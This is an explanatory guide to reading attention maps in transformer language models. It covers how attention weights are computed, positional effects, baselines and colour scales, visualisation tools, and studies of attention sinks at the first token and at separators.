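# How to Read Attention Maps in Transformer Language Models: Columns at Line Breaks, Diagonals from Repeated Text, and Positional Artefacts

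## What an attention map shows

An attention map is a square grid of numbers from inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Each map is for one piece of text and one attention head, a small unit that moves information from earlier parts of the text to later ones. Each number is the share of one token's attention that goes to another, where a token is a word or part of a word. Researchers usually plot the grid as an image in which larger shares are brighter, and the same few patterns recur. Vertical bars appear at the first token, at punctuation and at line breaks. Diagonal lines run down the image, and shorter diagonal stripes appear where the text repeats itself.

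Attention maps are popular partly because one pass of a text through the model produces all of them, and anyone can look at a picture. They are also easy to misread, because a bright line can come from the words in the text, the positions of the tokens, or the way someone drew the image, and the results can look exactly alike. To tell these causes apart, a reader needs to know something about how the model computes attention weights.

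### Tokens, layers and heads

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that tokenizers typically merge a space into the word after it, so "Ralph" in mid-sentence can be a single token while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". Tokenizers treat a line break like any other character, and depending on the tokenizer it becomes its own token or part of a token that also holds spaces or a second line break. In code, a single token of merged whitespace can include the indentation of the next line, so a bright bar "at a line break" may be at a token that contains more than a line break.

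The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a standard layer, several attention heads run in parallel, and then a second component, the MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. The heads and the MLP each add their output to the running vector, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Only the heads move information between tokens. By the middle of the model, the vector at the position of "cat" also contains information that earlier heads brought in from other tokens. The map's axis still labels that position "cat", but a head in layer 20 uses the information accumulated there.

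Every head in every layer has its own attention map. OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for each text. The largest StarCoder2 code model produces 1,920, according to *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026). Any single map in a paper is therefore one that someone chose from many.

### How the numbers in a row arise

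For every token, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream. The query stands for what the token looks for, the key for what other tokens can match it on, and the value for what it passes on if they do. To fill row *i* of the map, the head takes the query of token *i*, multiplies it with the key of each token *j* up to and including *i* itself, and scales the result:

$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A(i,j) = \frac{\exp(\ell_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(\ell_{ik})}$$

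Here *d* is the number of entries in a query or key, and ℓ is the logit. The second formula is the softmax, which turns a row of logits into positive shares that sum to 1. The limit *k* ≤ *i* is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because the model is trained to predict the next token. The model applies the mask by adding 0 to every permitted logit and minus infinity to every forbidden one (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*). The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get a share of zero.

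For a worked case, take the four tokens "Rain", " fell", "." and a line break, and a head with *d* = 64, so that √*d* is 8. With invented dot products, the row for the line break comes out like this:

| | "Rain" | " fell" | "." | line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| query · key | 16 | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| logit | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| exponential | 7.39 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| share | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

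The exponentials sum to 11.48, and dividing each by that sum gives the last line. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all four would leave the shares unchanged. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's always gets 2.72 times its share, and one whose logit is 2 higher gets 7.39 times. Each share also depends on the other logits in the row. If the logit for "Rain" rose from 2 to 5, the share of the full stop would fall from 0.24 to 0.02 with its own logit unchanged. An entry can therefore be dim even when the token is a fairly good match. And because the shares must sum to 1, a row cannot show that nothing earlier was relevant.

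In this report, each row is a token that attends and each column is a token that receives attention. "Attend" here means only that the share of attention is large. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) uses the same layout for its maps of 64-token texts. Each map is a 64-by-64 grid whose upper right half is empty because the mask blocks attention there. The top row has a single entry, which is always 1.

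Some attention pictures use a layout other than a grid. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced a tool that writes the text twice, in two parallel lists, and draws lines between them. A head whose tokens all attend to the first token makes a triangle in this drawing and a column in a grid. A head whose tokens attend to themselves makes horizontal stripes in this drawing and a diagonal in a grid.

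### The basic shapes

Five small maps of eight tokens each show the most important shapes. A hash marks an entry that stands out in its row, and a dot marks a small entry.

```
       column     offset     repeat     block      scattered
  1    #          #          #          #          #
  2    #.         #.         #.         ##         #.
  3    ..#        .#.        #..        ###        .#.
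  4    ..#.       ..#.       #...       ####       #...
  5    ..#..      ...#.      #....      ....#      ...#.
  6    ..#...     ....#.     .#....     ....##     .#....
  7    ..#....    .....#.    ..#....    ....###    ....#..
  8    ..#.....   ......#.   ...#....   ....####   ..#.....
```

In the first map, token 3 has a *column*. It starts on the main diagonal, because earlier tokens can't attend to token 3, and runs to the bottom edge.

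The second map has a *fixed-offset diagonal*, which means each token attends to the one a constant distance back, in this case one token. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a real example in head 4 of layer 13 of the Qwen2.5-1.5B model. Names for these patterns vary. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) calls such lines "slashes", whereas *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) uses "diagonal attention" for tokens that attend to themselves, at distance zero.

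For the third map, suppose the text is X A B C Y A B C. The text repeats from the sixth token on, and each repeated token attends to its earlier copy four places back. This pattern is a *repeat stripe*. On a small patch of the map, it looks like a fixed-offset diagonal, but it starts only where the second copy starts, and its offset depends on the gap between the copies. Dentan and colleagues found that adding tokens to a repeated sequence shifts the line without changing its nature.

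In the fourth map, the text has two sentences of four tokens each, and every token attends evenly within its own sentence. Each sentence forms a *block*, which the causal mask cuts down to a triangle. *VecAttention* (2026) reports block-like clusters of attention in maps from Llama-3-8B, along with concentration near the diagonal and at the first tokens.

The last map shows *scattered points* that form no line. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, connect this pattern with retrieval heads, which attend to relevant material anywhere in the context, and suggest why other heads are more regular. When the query hardly changes from one token to the next, successive rows score the keys in nearly the same way, so the bright entries stay in place or move smoothly. They jump when the query changes a lot. Their examples from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B fit this explanation,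 though they note that steady queries are common but far from universal among heads.

Real maps mix these shapes. Li and colleagues ran grade-school mathematics problems through Qwen3-4B and sorted the heads by how far back they attend on average. The short-range group showed a sawtooth along the diagonal, with attention staying close within a phrase and reaching further back where a new phrase began. The long-range group showed vertical stripes. Each pattern is an average over many heads, so an individual head may not look like either.

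The list of five is also incomplete. Katzy and colleagues trained an image model on 72 million attention maps from StarCoder2 to group them by appearance. Besides diagonals and vertical lines, they found squares with bright diagonals inside, which they had not seen in earlier work, and they concluded that the field needs a finer taxonomy. When they fed the language models random tokens, few of the structures appeared and the squares vanished. They take this as a hint that squares mark heads doing meaningful computation, but the evidence is weak because they compared only a handful of examples by eye.

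### Where a head attends and what it copies

The map is only half of what a head does. The output of the head at token *i* is

$$\sum_{j \le i} A(i,j)\, W_O W_V x_j$$

where *x<sub>j</sub>* is the residual stream at token *j*, the matrix *W<sub>V</sub>* turns it into a value, and *W<sub>O</sub>* writes the result back at token *i*. Elhage and colleagues split the head accordingly. The QK circuit, which consists of the query and key weights, determines *A* and so determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, which consists of the value and output weights, determines what the head copies from there. To show that the two come apart, they suggest running a model twice: once to collect all its maps, and a second time with those maps frozen in place. In the simplified models they studied, which have attention heads and no MLPs, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

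One of their examples, from a one-layer model, illustrates the split. Suppose a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". The OV circuit's output depends only on "keep", not on which word is attending to it, so it promotes both "mind" and "bay" in both places. The head therefore also raises the odds of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", and Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this sort. The attention map would show two bright entries in the column for "keep", but not the words the head promotes. Two heads with identical maps can copy different things, and even a large attention weight adds almost nothing to a head's output if the value vector is very short.

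### How position enters the map

The product of a query and a key does not by itself depend on the order of the tokens. Early models such as GPT-2 therefore start by adding a learned vector for each position in the text to the vector of the token there. Queries and keys then contain information about both the token and its position.

Most current models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, instead; *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. RoPE treats each query and key as a set of two-number pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose one pair turns by 10 degrees per position. A query at position 7 turns by 70 degrees and a key at position 5 by 50, a difference of 20. Move both tokens 100 places further on and the difference is still 20. In general, with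 *R(i)* for the rotation at position *i*,

$$\langle R(i)\,q,\; R(j)\,k \rangle = q^{\top} R(j-i)\, k$$

so for a given query and key the logit depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where the pair stands, which is what makes fixed-offset diagonals easy to produce.

The causal mask also carries positional information, even without positional embeddings. Each row's weights sum to 1, and row *i* spreads them over *i* tokens. A head with equal logits everywhere therefore gives a weight of 1 in the first row, 0.5 to each token in the second, and 0.01 to each in the hundredth. Its map is bright at the top and fades downwards because the same total is divided among more tokens, although the head has no preference for any of them.

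Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, looked for traces of absolute position in three families of RoPE models by comparing runs with and without the causal mask. For the first five tokens, they attribute 80% of the trace to the mask in Qwen-2.5-3B, 62% in Llama-3.2-3B and 49% in Mistral-7B. The rest comes through the residual stream, and they attribute it to the first token, which can attend only to itself and so has the same vector at each layer whatever text follows. This split assumes that the contributions add up, which they call approximate. The whole effect is small past the first 25 tokens.

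### The first catalogues, 2019

*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of these shapes. BERT, an older Google model, has no causal mask, so its maps fill the whole square. The paper sorts them into five classes: vertical, diagonal, vertical plus diagonal, block, and heterogeneous. Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 maps by hand, trained a classifier that reached an F1 score of 0.86 (1 would be perfect), and ran it over a set of language tasks. It labelled between 32% and 61% of maps as heterogeneous, depending on the task. They hoped to find most of the linguistically interesting heads in this class, since the vertical stripes fell almost entirely on BERT's special delimiter tokens. But the class held every map that didn't fit the other four, so they called its size an upper bound on the share of linguistically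 interesting maps.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, mapped attention in GPT-2 small on sentences from Wikipedia. They found one head that attends to the previous token, one that spreads its attention evenly, and one that picks out words in repeated phrases. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token, which they excluded from their analysis as uninformative. They also scored how much each head's map varies from text to text, with 0 for a map that never changes. Head 11 of layer 4, the previous-token head, had the lowest score, 0.004. It also matched grammatical relations between words better than any other head, with 42% of its attention on grammatically linked pairs. But neighbouring words in their corpus have a 42% chance of being linked this way, so a head that always attends one token back would get about the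 same result without tracking grammar.

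## Making a map that can be read

Brightness in a map has to be compared with a baseline, just as the grammar score of GPT-2's previous-token head had to be. The choice of text, the tokenizer, averaging and the colour scale can all produce or erase a pattern.

### The text and its first token

A text of ten tokens gives a map small enough to check entry by entry, but too many explanations fit it. If two tokens attend four places back, the cause could be a fixed offset, a repeated word or chance. With a few hundred tokens, most columns span many rows, and such coincidences are rarer. The lines of text should also differ in length. In a table with ten tokens to a row, a head that attends to the cell above and a head that always attends ten tokens back both produce a diagonal ten places off the main one. If the lines have 7, 12 and 9 tokens, only the head that always attends ten tokens back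 still produces a straight diagonal.

Adding text at the end leaves the existing rows unchanged, because earlier tokens can't attend to later ones. Adding text at the start can change every row, even if the addition is a single BOS token. TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting the inside of language models, adds this token by default, even for models trained without one. It does this because heads tend to use the first position as a resting state, according to the library's *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*.

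With a BOS token, most of this resting attention falls on a token that isn't part of the text, which makes the first word's column easier to interpret. Without one, the bright column usually moves to the first word, where a reader can mistake it for a response to that word. However, adding BOS shifts every position by one and gives a model trained without it an unfamiliar input. The TransformerLens documentation attributes most off-by-one errors to the library's BOS setting and recommends turning it off when the input is a fragment of a longer prompt. The library's text-generation function ignores this setting and follows the tokenizer's default, so token 40 in one map may be token 39 in another.

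### Line breaks and indentation

Tokenizers differ most in how they treat whitespace. Below are the pieces that two of them make of a line of code, a line break and an indented "return", with ␣ for a space and ⏎ for the line break:

```
GPT-2     if | ␣x | :  | ⏎ | ␣ | ␣ | ␣ | ␣return
Llama 3   if | ␣x | :⏎ | ␣␣␣ | ␣return
```

Llama 3's tokenizer joins a line break to the punctuation before it, so a bright column at the third token could be due to the colon, the line break or the combination. Changing the map's colours can't separate them. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps the line break separate but splits the indentation into single spaces. If a head gives 0.60 of its attention to the whitespace before "return", the map may show four columns of 0.15 instead of the one bright column that a coarser tokenizer would produce. The tokenizer also changes distances. The word "return" comes five tokens after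 the colon in GPT-2 and two tokens after it in Llama 3, so the same relation in the text falls on different diagonals.

The split into tokens also depends on the neighbouring text. According to TransformerLens, a prompt joined from two parts may not split the way the parts did. Its `to_str_tokens` function lists the actual tokens. These make useful axis labels, with a visible symbol for each line break because the most interesting columns would otherwise have blank labels.

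### One text or an average

A map of one text shows everything the head did on that text, including quirks of the text itself. Averaging the maps of many texts, position by position, removes these quirks but also weakens patterns that depend on where particular tokens appear. Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the last line break, and each of 20 texts has one line break, each at a different position. In the rows after the last of these positions, each of those 20 columns averages about 0.04. A head that gives 0.80 to the previous token still shows 0.80 after averaging, because the previous token is one place back in every text. An averaged map therefore favours positional patterns, and doesn't show that a head ignores content.

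The opposite error occurs when all the texts share a template. If the instruction always ends with a line break at token 12, the average keeps a sharp column there, which looks positional although the line break may be its cause. An average of 0.09 could also mean either that every text had 0.09 or that one text in ten had 0.90 and the rest had 0. To avoid these problems, one can score each text separately, for example by the attention its line breaks receive, and look at the spread of the scores.

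*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers another way to view many texts at once. It plots the queries and keys of one head from many inputs as points in a single scatterplot, where a query tends to lie near the keys it matches. Raw queries and keys often form two separate clouds, so the method first shifts all the keys by the same vector. This adds the same amount to every logit in a given query's row, so the attention map doesn't change. The scatterplot shows which kinds of tokens match each other across texts, but it reduces 64 dimensions to two or three, and a reader can't recover an individual attention weight from it.

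### The colour scale

The top left entry of a causal map is always 1, so a linear colour scale that adjusts to the largest entry always runs up to 1. This scale gives a fair picture of where most of the attention goes, but it makes small entries hard to see. On a screen with 256 levels of grey, an entry of 0.004 gets level 1 and an entry of 0.020 gets level 5. Both look black, although one is five times the other.

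On a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1, the same two entries reach 20% and 43% of full brightness, and faint diagonals and secondary columns become visible. But readers can no longer add up a row by eye, because the step from 0.001 to 0.01 looks as large as the step from 0.1 to 1. If the scale's lower limit is very low, negligible weights also show up as texture.

Resting attention often makes the first column so bright that people leave it out. If they only blank it and adjust the colours, the other entries keep their values. If they also rescale each row so that the other entries sum to 1, a row with 0.98 on the first token has its remaining 0.02 multiplied by 50. An entry of 0.01 becomes 0.50, and a resting head appears to attend strongly to other tokens. A map without its first column should come with the average share of attention that the column held.

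A small image can also erase patterns. A map of 2,000 tokens in an image 500 pixels wide has four tokens to a pixel. Some plotting programs average the four, which cuts a one-token column to about a quarter of its brightness, and others keep only one token in four. Plotting a smaller piece of the map at full size is safer.

### What a head with no preference looks like

A uniform head, with equal logits everywhere, has *A(i,j)* = 1/*i*. Each row is perfectly flat, yet the averages down the columns are not. With *n* tokens in the text, the average of column *j* over the rows that can see it is

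$$\frac{1}{n-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac{1}{i}$$

For a text of 100 tokens this gives:

| Column | Rows that can see it | Average over those rows | Average over all 100 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 91 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| 50 | 51 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 90 | 11 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

The average for column 1 is almost four times that for column 50, and more than seven times if the rows where column 50 is masked are included. Most of the difference comes from the early rows. The first ten supply over half of column 1's total, and column 50 is masked in all of them. Column averages that rise towards the left, or a bright top-left corner in a map, can therefore appear without any preference for early tokens.

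The simplest fix is to multiply each row by its number, which makes the entries *i* · *A(i,j)*. The uniform head then has a 1 everywhere, and an entry of 3 means three times the weight that uniform attention would give. Entries on this scale can reach at most 2 in the second row and 100 in the hundredth, so it is best to leave out the first 20 rows or so.

Heads close to uniform exist, and they are hard to recognise by eye. When Vig drew the attention of head 10 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small as lines between two lists, it seemed to spread roughly evenly over the earlier words, except the first. A more detailed view, which included the individual entries of the head's queries and keys, showed that the attention falls off steadily with distance. The queries were nearly identical for every token except the first, which suggested to Vig that the weights hardly depend on the content of the text.

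In some models, certain layers restrict attention to a sliding window of the last *w* tokens, and maps of these layers need a different baseline. The even share is 1/*i* until the window is full and 1/*w* afterwards. The window leaves the lower left of the map empty regardless of the text.

### Scoring columns and diagonals

With a baseline in hand, numbers can replace the judgement that a line "looks bright". For a column at token *j* and a diagonal *k* places back, take the averages

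$$C(j)=\frac{1}{n-j}\sum_{i=j+1}^{n}A(i,j), \qquad D(k)=\frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n}A(i,i-k)$$

The column score leaves out the token's attention to itself, since a column is about later tokens. For a uniform head, both averages take the same form:

$$U(m)=\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\frac{1}{i}$$

The ratios *C(j)*/*U(j)* and *D(k)*/*U(k)* then give the strength of a line relative to a head with no preference. Here is an invented map of six tokens:

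| | "Rain" | " fell" | "." | line break | "Sun" | " rose" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rain" | 1.00 | | | | | |
| " fell" | 0.70 | 0.30 | | | | |
| "." | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | | | |
| line break | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | | |
| "Sun" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | |
| " rose" | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The last row needs a correction before any scoring, because its entries sum to 1.15. Checking row sums catches such slips, and with 0.00 for "Sun" the row is valid. The scores are:

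| | Average | Uniform | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column at "Rain" | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| Column at the line break | 0.60 | 0.18 | 3.3 |
| Diagonal one place back | 0.42 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| Diagonal two places back | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1.2 |

A plain average over all six rows, self-attention included, would give 0.46 for "Rain" and 0.23 for the line break, wrongly ranking "Rain" higher. The comparison with the uniform head shows that "Rain" gets little more than an even share of attention, while the line break gets over three times an even share.

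Part of the score for the diagonal one place back comes from the line break, because "Sun" directly follows it and attends to it with a weight of 0.60. Without that entry, the ratio drops from 1.4 to 1.2. A column crosses each diagonal at most once, so one column has little effect on a diagonal's score in a text of several hundred tokens, but many short lines can still inflate it.

A weakness of the ratio is that its maximum depends on position. In a text of 100 tokens, a column that receives all the attention of every later token scores about 24 at token 1 and about 95 at token 90. The token-90 score is also based on only ten rows, so it is best to give the plain average and the number of rows next to the ratio.

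### Tools for current models

The head view and model view in Vig's *BertViz* still work with recent models, because they accept the attention weights of any standard transformer in the format that Hugging Face's Transformers library returns. The neuron view, which shows the entries of query and key vectors, supports only modified copies of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. *BertViz* is slow on long texts, but users can restrict it to a few layers.

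Getting the weights out of the model is harder than drawing them. Basic attention, which Hugging Face's library calls "eager", stores the full map in memory, while faster implementations such as FlashAttention process it in small blocks and never store it whole. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that all the implementations perform the same computation, so an eager run gives the right map, up to rounding, even for a model that normally uses a faster one. But the default is SDPA, PyTorch's optimised version, and the sample code for *BertViz* requests the weights without choosing an implementation. With a current model, the user can get the weights by loading it with `attn_implementation="eager"` or switching afterwards with `set_attn_implementation("eager")`.

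Memory limits how long the text can be. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 maps. At two bytes per entry, these take about half a gigabyte for 500 tokens and 137 gigabytes for 8,192 tokens. For long texts, saving the queries and keys of one head and computing only the rows of interest uses less memory.

TransformerLens is the more convenient choice for anyone who also wants to intervene in the model later. Older versions reimplemented every architecture, and support for new models lagged behind. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, describes a replacement that wraps the original Hugging Face model, and it supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models at its release in April 2026. Older tutorials use a loader called `HookedTransformer`, which still runs but which the maintainers intend to remove in the next major version. This code, based on the library's guide TransformerLens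 for moving to version 3, reads out GPT-2's previous-token head:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

text = "Rain fell.\nSun rose"
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)
A = cache["blocks.4.attn.hook_pattern"][0, 11]   # layer 4, head 11
print(model.to_str_tokens(text))
```

Layers, heads, and the rows and columns of `A` are numbered from 0 here. *pattern-lens*, which builds on TransformerLens, saves the maps of many prompts, draws figures from them and lets the user compare models, layers and heads in a browser. CircuitsVis, a notebook widget, needs only a list of tokens and an array of weights, so the model's age doesn't matter. mlxterp's *Attention Visualization Guide* offers similar interactive views and automatic detection of head types. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues,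 2026) introduces an interactive tool that Anthropic built for finding patterns across a whole body of text.

OpenAI's gpt-oss adds a learned logit, which belongs to no token, to each head's softmax, so the visible shares in a row sum to less than 1 and the even share is smaller than 1/*i*. According to Hugging Face's *gpt oss*, SDPA can't run this model because the extra logit requires access to the logits before the softmax. Mamba-2 has no attention heads. TransformerLens can compute a comparable matrix for it, but that matrix doesn't come from a softmax, so the uniform baseline doesn't apply.

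In a map from a standard causal model, the upper right half should be zero and each row should sum to 1. Both are worth checking before reading the map, because custom code can break the mask without an error message. Hugging Face describes a common mistake in which the user marks permitted entries with 1 and forbidden ones with 0, although the model adds these numbers to the logits. The forbidden tokens then stay in the softmax, and a permitted token gets only 2.72 times the weight of a forbidden one with the same original logit. The rows still sum to 1, so this error is visible only in the upper right half.

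## Reading columns at the first token and at separators

The brightest shape in most maps from a standard language model is a column at the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 78% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B give this token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. The token is usually BOS, which is identical in every text and so can't be informative about any of them. A token that draws a lot of attention despite being uninformative is called an attention sink. Other sinks form at separators, such as full stops, line breaks and the special tokens that mark the end of a passage.

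### Where unused attention goes

Because each row sums to 1, a head that responds to one specific thing must still attend somewhere when the text doesn't contain it. Spreading its attention evenly would add an average of unrelated tokens to the residual stream, whereas giving nearly all of it to one token with a short value vector adds almost nothing.

Barbero and colleagues give an example from the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to the apostrophe, and otherwise it attends to BOS. Here is a simplified map of such a head:

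```
BOS    #
It     #.
'      #..
s      ..#.
Ann    #....
'      #.....
s      .....#.
hat    #.......
```

The column at BOS has two gaps, which are the rows where the head attends mainly to other tokens. The column is worth keeping in view because it shows where these rows are, even though BOS itself is uninformative. If a head's column has no gaps, the text may not contain whatever the head responds to.

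### BERT's columns at special tokens

*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) described this pattern years before it had a name. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, most of them 128 tokens long. BERT's input format puts a [CLS] token at the start and, in these passages, a [SEP] token after each of two paragraphs. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP]. If attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens, the two [SEP] tokens would get about 1.6%. Early layers attended heavily to [CLS], and the deepest layers attended heavily to full stops and commas.

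Clark and colleagues concluded that [SEP] serves as a "no-op", a way for an attention head to do nothing. In one head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. They also considered whether [SEP] gathers information about its paragraph for other heads to use. If it did, it should attend broadly to the paragraph, but over 90% of its attention went to itself and the other [SEP].

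To check this, they computed how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's prediction error. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, changing it slightly has very little effect. This supports the no-op reading, though the result covers only small changes and can't be used to predict the effect of removing the whole column.

Kovaleva and colleagues expected some of BERT's columns to mark linguistically important words, so they measured the attention that nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words receive in each head, before and after training BERT on particular tasks. Training increased attention to nouns and direct objects in some heads, and to negation words on one task, but the amounts were negligible compared with the attention to [CLS] and [SEP]. A bright column in BERT is therefore a poor guide to which words matter for the task.

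### How the first position stands out

BERT's attention heads can easily identify special tokens, whose embeddings are unlike those of any word. It is harder to explain how heads in a RoPE model identify the first position, because RoPE gives them no direct way to distinguish token 1 from token 501.

The causal mask makes the first token different from later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head returns only that token's value, while later tokens can receive an average of several values. This difference exists from the first layer, and later layers can build on it.

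Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested both explanations on five models, using 100 passages of 64 tokens without a BOS token. In one test they gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position. In another they forced token 16 to attend only to itself in every layer. The table shows the percentage of heads in which a token received more than 0.3 of the attention on average. A head that spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can see would give the first of 64 tokens about 0.07 on average.

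| Model | Token 1, normal | Token 1, key rotation changed | Token 16, normal | Token 16, attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93 | 93 | 1 | 84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92 | 91 | 0 | 74 |
| Qwen2-7B | 82 | 79 | 0 | 51 |
| Pythia-1B | 73 | 75 | 0 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 15 | 4 | 15 |

In four of the models, changing the rotation left the column almost intact, and cutting token 16 off from the other tokens created a new column at that token. Mistral hardly has a first-token sink without BOS, and it responded weakly. The rotation test changed only the first token's key, so it doesn't rule out every contribution from RoPE.

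A further experiment separated the effect of a position attending to itself from the effect of it receiving an unmixed value. It used texts made of one token repeated 64 times, in which all the values are the same, so averaging them changes nothing. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position in such a text developed the unusual internal state that normally marks the first token. When a different token was inserted early in the text, only the positions before it reliably kept that state. Three of the five models showed this pattern consistently, while the effect in Mistral and Pythia was weaker and depended on the tokens.

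This internal state consists of *massive activations*, a few entries in a token's vector that can be thousands of times larger than usual. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how they arise in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of the second layer has a few outputs that grow with the square of the match between its input and one particular direction. These outputs become very large for the few tokens that match well. They stay in the residual stream, because later layers only add to it, until the MLP of layer 31 cancels them by adding the opposite values.

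Massive activations can produce a column because current models rescale each token's vector to a fixed length before every attention block. In a vector with one entry of 1,000 and 4,095 entries of about size 1, the rescaling turns the large entry into about 64 and the others into about 0.06. Almost nothing of the original word is left, so the token's key is nearly the same in every text. A head can then learn queries that all match this key to some degree, which produces a column.

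Sinks can also form in other ways. When Sun and colleagues changed how the model rescales its vectors, the massive activations disappeared but the sinks stayed. GPT-2 has no RoPE, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) attributes its sink to three parts working together: a constant that the model adds to every query, the first MLP's treatment of the position vector, and the key weights. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. A causal mask isn't always necessary either, since BERT has sinks without one. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found sinks throughout the text, often at punctuation, in models that use RoPE, and some of these sinks moved.

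BOS also attracts attention when it isn't the first token. When Kiya and colleagues swapped it with token 16, 76% of heads in Llama-2-7B and 43% in Llama-3.2-3B had a sink at its new position, but about 90% of heads in each model still had one at position 1. In Mistral, 64% of heads had a sink at the new position and only 17% had one at position 1.

Ruscio and colleagues moved BOS to position 8 and concluded that the sink belongs to the token. They also found that a random uncommon word in first place in Llama-3.2-1B received less than 0.05 of the attention, even in the strongest head. This is hard to reconcile with the 92% that Kiya and colleagues found for ordinary first tokens in Llama-3.2-3B. The different model sizes and choices of first word may explain some of the gap. But with BOS at position 8, Ruscio and colleagues found that the token at position 0 still received 0.59, which is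 closer to Kiya and colleagues' result.

*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports a related experiment in which a fixed token occupied the same position throughout training. The fixed token replaced the first token as the sink when placed at position 2, but not when placed at about position 16 or later. A fixed token seems to have an advantage only if it comes early.

### Training with and without BOS

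A map can't show whether a model needs BOS or would use any first token the same way. Barbero and colleagues trained small language models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, with different arrangements of BOS. They measured the prediction loss and the sink on 100 new texts, again measuring the sink by counting heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average.

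| Training | Test input | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without BOS | text | 65% | 2.70 |
| BOS always first | BOS + text | 91% | 2.69 |
| BOS always first | text | 0.05% | 7.56 |

Models trained without BOS used whatever token came first as the sink, and they predicted text as well as models trained with it. When BOS always came first in training, the sink depended entirely on that token. Removing BOS then raised the loss to 7.56, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 7% to 0.05%.

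Good prediction does not require BOS, since the model trained without it did as well. The model in the last row did badly because it had never processed a text without BOS, and its heads had not learned to use any other token as a sink. A variant of the training supports this explanation. Its documents began with BOS, but they were joined and cut into pieces of fixed length, so many training pieces started in the middle of a document. Removing BOS at test time reduced the share of heads with a sink from 83% to 50%, but raised the loss only from 2.67 to 2.68.

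A similar failure gave attention sinks their name. To save memory, a program can keep the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that Xiao and colleagues found this works until the first few tokens are dropped, when the prediction error jumps by orders of magnitude. Also keeping just the first four tokens brings the error back down.

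It is useful to know how a model was trained before removing BOS from its input, because a model that always had BOS in training malfunctions without it, and the resulting map shows that malfunction.

### Columns that begin in the middle layers

Some columns appear only in later layers, at tokens far into the text. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied these columns in long solutions to mathematics problems. In DeepSeek-14B, BOS and the two tokens after it were sinks in the usual way. Tokens 1120, 2768 and 9530 behaved like ordinary tokens up to layer 22 and then became sinks.

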